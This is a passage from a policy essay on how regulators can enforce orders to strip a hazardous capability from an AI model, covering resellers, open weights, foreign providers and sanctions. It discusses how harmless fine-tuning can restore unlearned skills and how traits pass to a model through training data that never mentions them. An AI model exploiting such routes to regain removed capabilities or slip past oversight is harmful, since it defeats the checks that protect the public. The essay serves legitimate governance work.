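Even harmless fine-tuning can undo unlearning, so the sample that the developer tests should also include copies that customers trained on ordinary business records. If a customer holds the weights, the regulator may have to act against the customer directly, which can be difficult under European law. Under European Commission guidelines from July 2025, a company that modifies a general-purpose model normally becomes its provider only if it uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Restoring a hazardous skill could take a tiny fraction of that, in which case the company would not have a provider's duties,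 though other laws might still apply to what it did with the model.

Models trained on another model's outputs are the hardest to trace. Halden can list the ones it trained itself, but a competitor could collect Tern 3's answers through ordinary accounts and train a model on them. In January 2025, OpenAI said it had evidence that the Chinese company DeepSeek had used OpenAI models' outputs in this way. An order against Halden wouldn't bind such a competitor, but it could require Halden to look for customers who collect answers in bulk and report them, so that the regulator can act against them separately.

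Removing the dangerous answers from the new model's training data may not be enough either, at least for behaviours. In 2025 Alex Cloud and colleagues made a model favour owls and had it write lists of numbers. A second model trained on those lists also came to favour owls, although the lists never mentioned them. The effect disappeared when the two models had different base models. The experiment concerned a preference, not a skill like hacking, but it suggests that a regulator should test a successor directly instead of relying on inspecting its training data.

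A reseller's copy is easier to control because the reseller is a known business with a contract. The developer can send the reseller new weights, and an assessor can use cryptographic hashes to check that the reseller has installed them. But if the contract lets the reseller postpone updates for six months, the old model can remain on sale during that time even if the developer fully obeys the order.

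### When the weights are public

Once people have downloaded a model, nobody can recall it. In June 2022 Yannic Kilcher, who makes videos about machine learning, published GPT-4chan, a language model he had fine-tuned on more than three years of posts from an online forum notorious for racist abuse. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, blocked downloads within days. By then other people had copies of the weights, which remained available elsewhere, including on the Internet Archive.

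Withdrawal by the developer doesn't work much better. In August 2024 Runway deleted its copy of Stable Diffusion 1.5, a popular image generator, from Hugging Face, but other users soon reposted the model there.

A takedown can still be worthwhile because many people use whatever a well-known site offers and won't search elsewhere for a copy that might contain malware. If the host acts before the model becomes popular, fewer copies will exist. The order should cover altered files too. A host can block exact copies by their hash, but the hash changes if someone fine-tunes the model slightly or stores it at lower numerical precision. To catch altered versions, the host would have to compare the weights or test what the model can do.

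The regulator also needs a legal basis for requiring the host to act. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting site can lose its protection from liability if it knows about illegal content and leaves it up. But a model isn't illegal merely because it can provide detailed information about viruses. Unless a statute bans publishing models with a particular capability, the host could refuse to remove the model.

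Businesses that use the model are a better target for an order. A company that sells access to an open-weight model has customers, bank accounts and usually an address, so a regulator can require it to add a classifier or stop offering the model, just as it could with a closed one. Such an order would protect the many people who never run a model themselves and make the capability less convenient to misuse, but it would not stop a skilled attacker with a private copy.

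The best time to act is before the weights are published. A developer can still publish them after a mistaken two-month delay, but nobody can undo a mistaken release. The developer can also build in protections before publication, such as leaving hazardous documents out of the training data, which resists further training better than unlearning does. If a model is already public, a regulator can still order the developer to test its next release. This is useful if the next model would be much more capable, because attackers would otherwise switch to it.

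### Providers in other countries

Clearview's resistance shows that it is hard to enforce an order against a company with no local presence, and open weights make this harder still. In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data. DeepSeek had told the authority that it did not operate in Italy and that European law did not apply to it. Its app disappeared from the Italian app stores, but Italians could still download the weights of its R1 model and run them on their own machines. The order may still have achieved much of its purpose, because the authority was concerned about personal data, and people who run the model themselves don't send DeepSeek any. A similar order aimed at a weapons capability would have achieved very little, because the downloaded copies would still have that capability.

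A national regulator can still put pressure on local businesses that help a foreign provider reach users, such as app stores, cloud companies and payment processors. This pressure works best against consumer products, which depend on easy access. It doesn't stop a foreign government or a criminal group from using the model.

An order against a domestic company can also lose its purpose if a foreign model gives beginners as much help with controller attacks as Tern 3 does. The regulator should then either drop the order, as clause 7 allows, or seek a common rule with other countries. If foreign models are several months behind, acting alone may still be justified, because water companies could use the time to repair their controllers.

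### Sanctions for a relapse

A daily penalty, like the Dutch one against xAI, is simple to calculate and gives a company a reason to act quickly. But the company can treat it as a business expense. If Tern 3 earned Halden $2 million a day, a penalty of $100,000 a day would take 5% of that, and Halden might prefer to pay it while looking for a cheaper fix. The penalty should therefore rise with time or revenue. A cap makes sense for an occasional harmless failure but not for a company that refuses to comply.

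Contempt of court is more flexible. If a company disobeys a US court order, a judge can fine it until it obeys, restrict its business further or refer it for prosecution. In April 2025 a federal judge found that Apple had wilfully violated an order to let app developers direct customers to other ways of paying, and that one of its vice-presidents had lied under oath. She referred both to prosecutors. The risk of personal prosecution may deter executives more than a fine that shareholders pay. But contempt requires an order clear enough to prove a breach, and the order against LabMD was not. When an agency such as the FTC has issued the order itself, it also has to go to court before contempt is available.

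Suspension is the fastest way to protect the public. California took Waymo's cars off its freeways two days after the last three incidents, without having to set a fine. It could do so because Waymo needs a state permit. American AI developers generally don't need a licence to offer a model, so a removal order has to include its own power of suspension. Ideally this power would cover only the dangerous function, as California's ban covered freeways but not city streets. A regulator that could only suspend the whole model might be reluctant to act on a single relapse.

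Personal certification makes a named executive answer for the company's statements. In 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle FTC charges that it had violated a 2012 order, and Mark Zuckerberg has since had to certify the company's compliance every quarter. A false certificate can lead to civil or criminal penalties, which gives an executive a strong reason to ask difficult questions before signing. Certification is most useful for matters the company controls, such as which models it has trained and where it has sent the weights.

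Any of these sanctions could backfire by encouraging a company to hide a relapse. Regulators usually depend on the company to tell them what went wrong, so a company should face a far heavier penalty for concealing a failure than for reporting one. In October 2023, a driverless car run by Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another car had hit her. California suspended Cruise's permits three weeks later, partly because it believed the company had misrepresented the safety of its cars. Cruise later admitted that it had sent federal investigators a false report that left out the dragging, and paid a $500,000 criminal fine.
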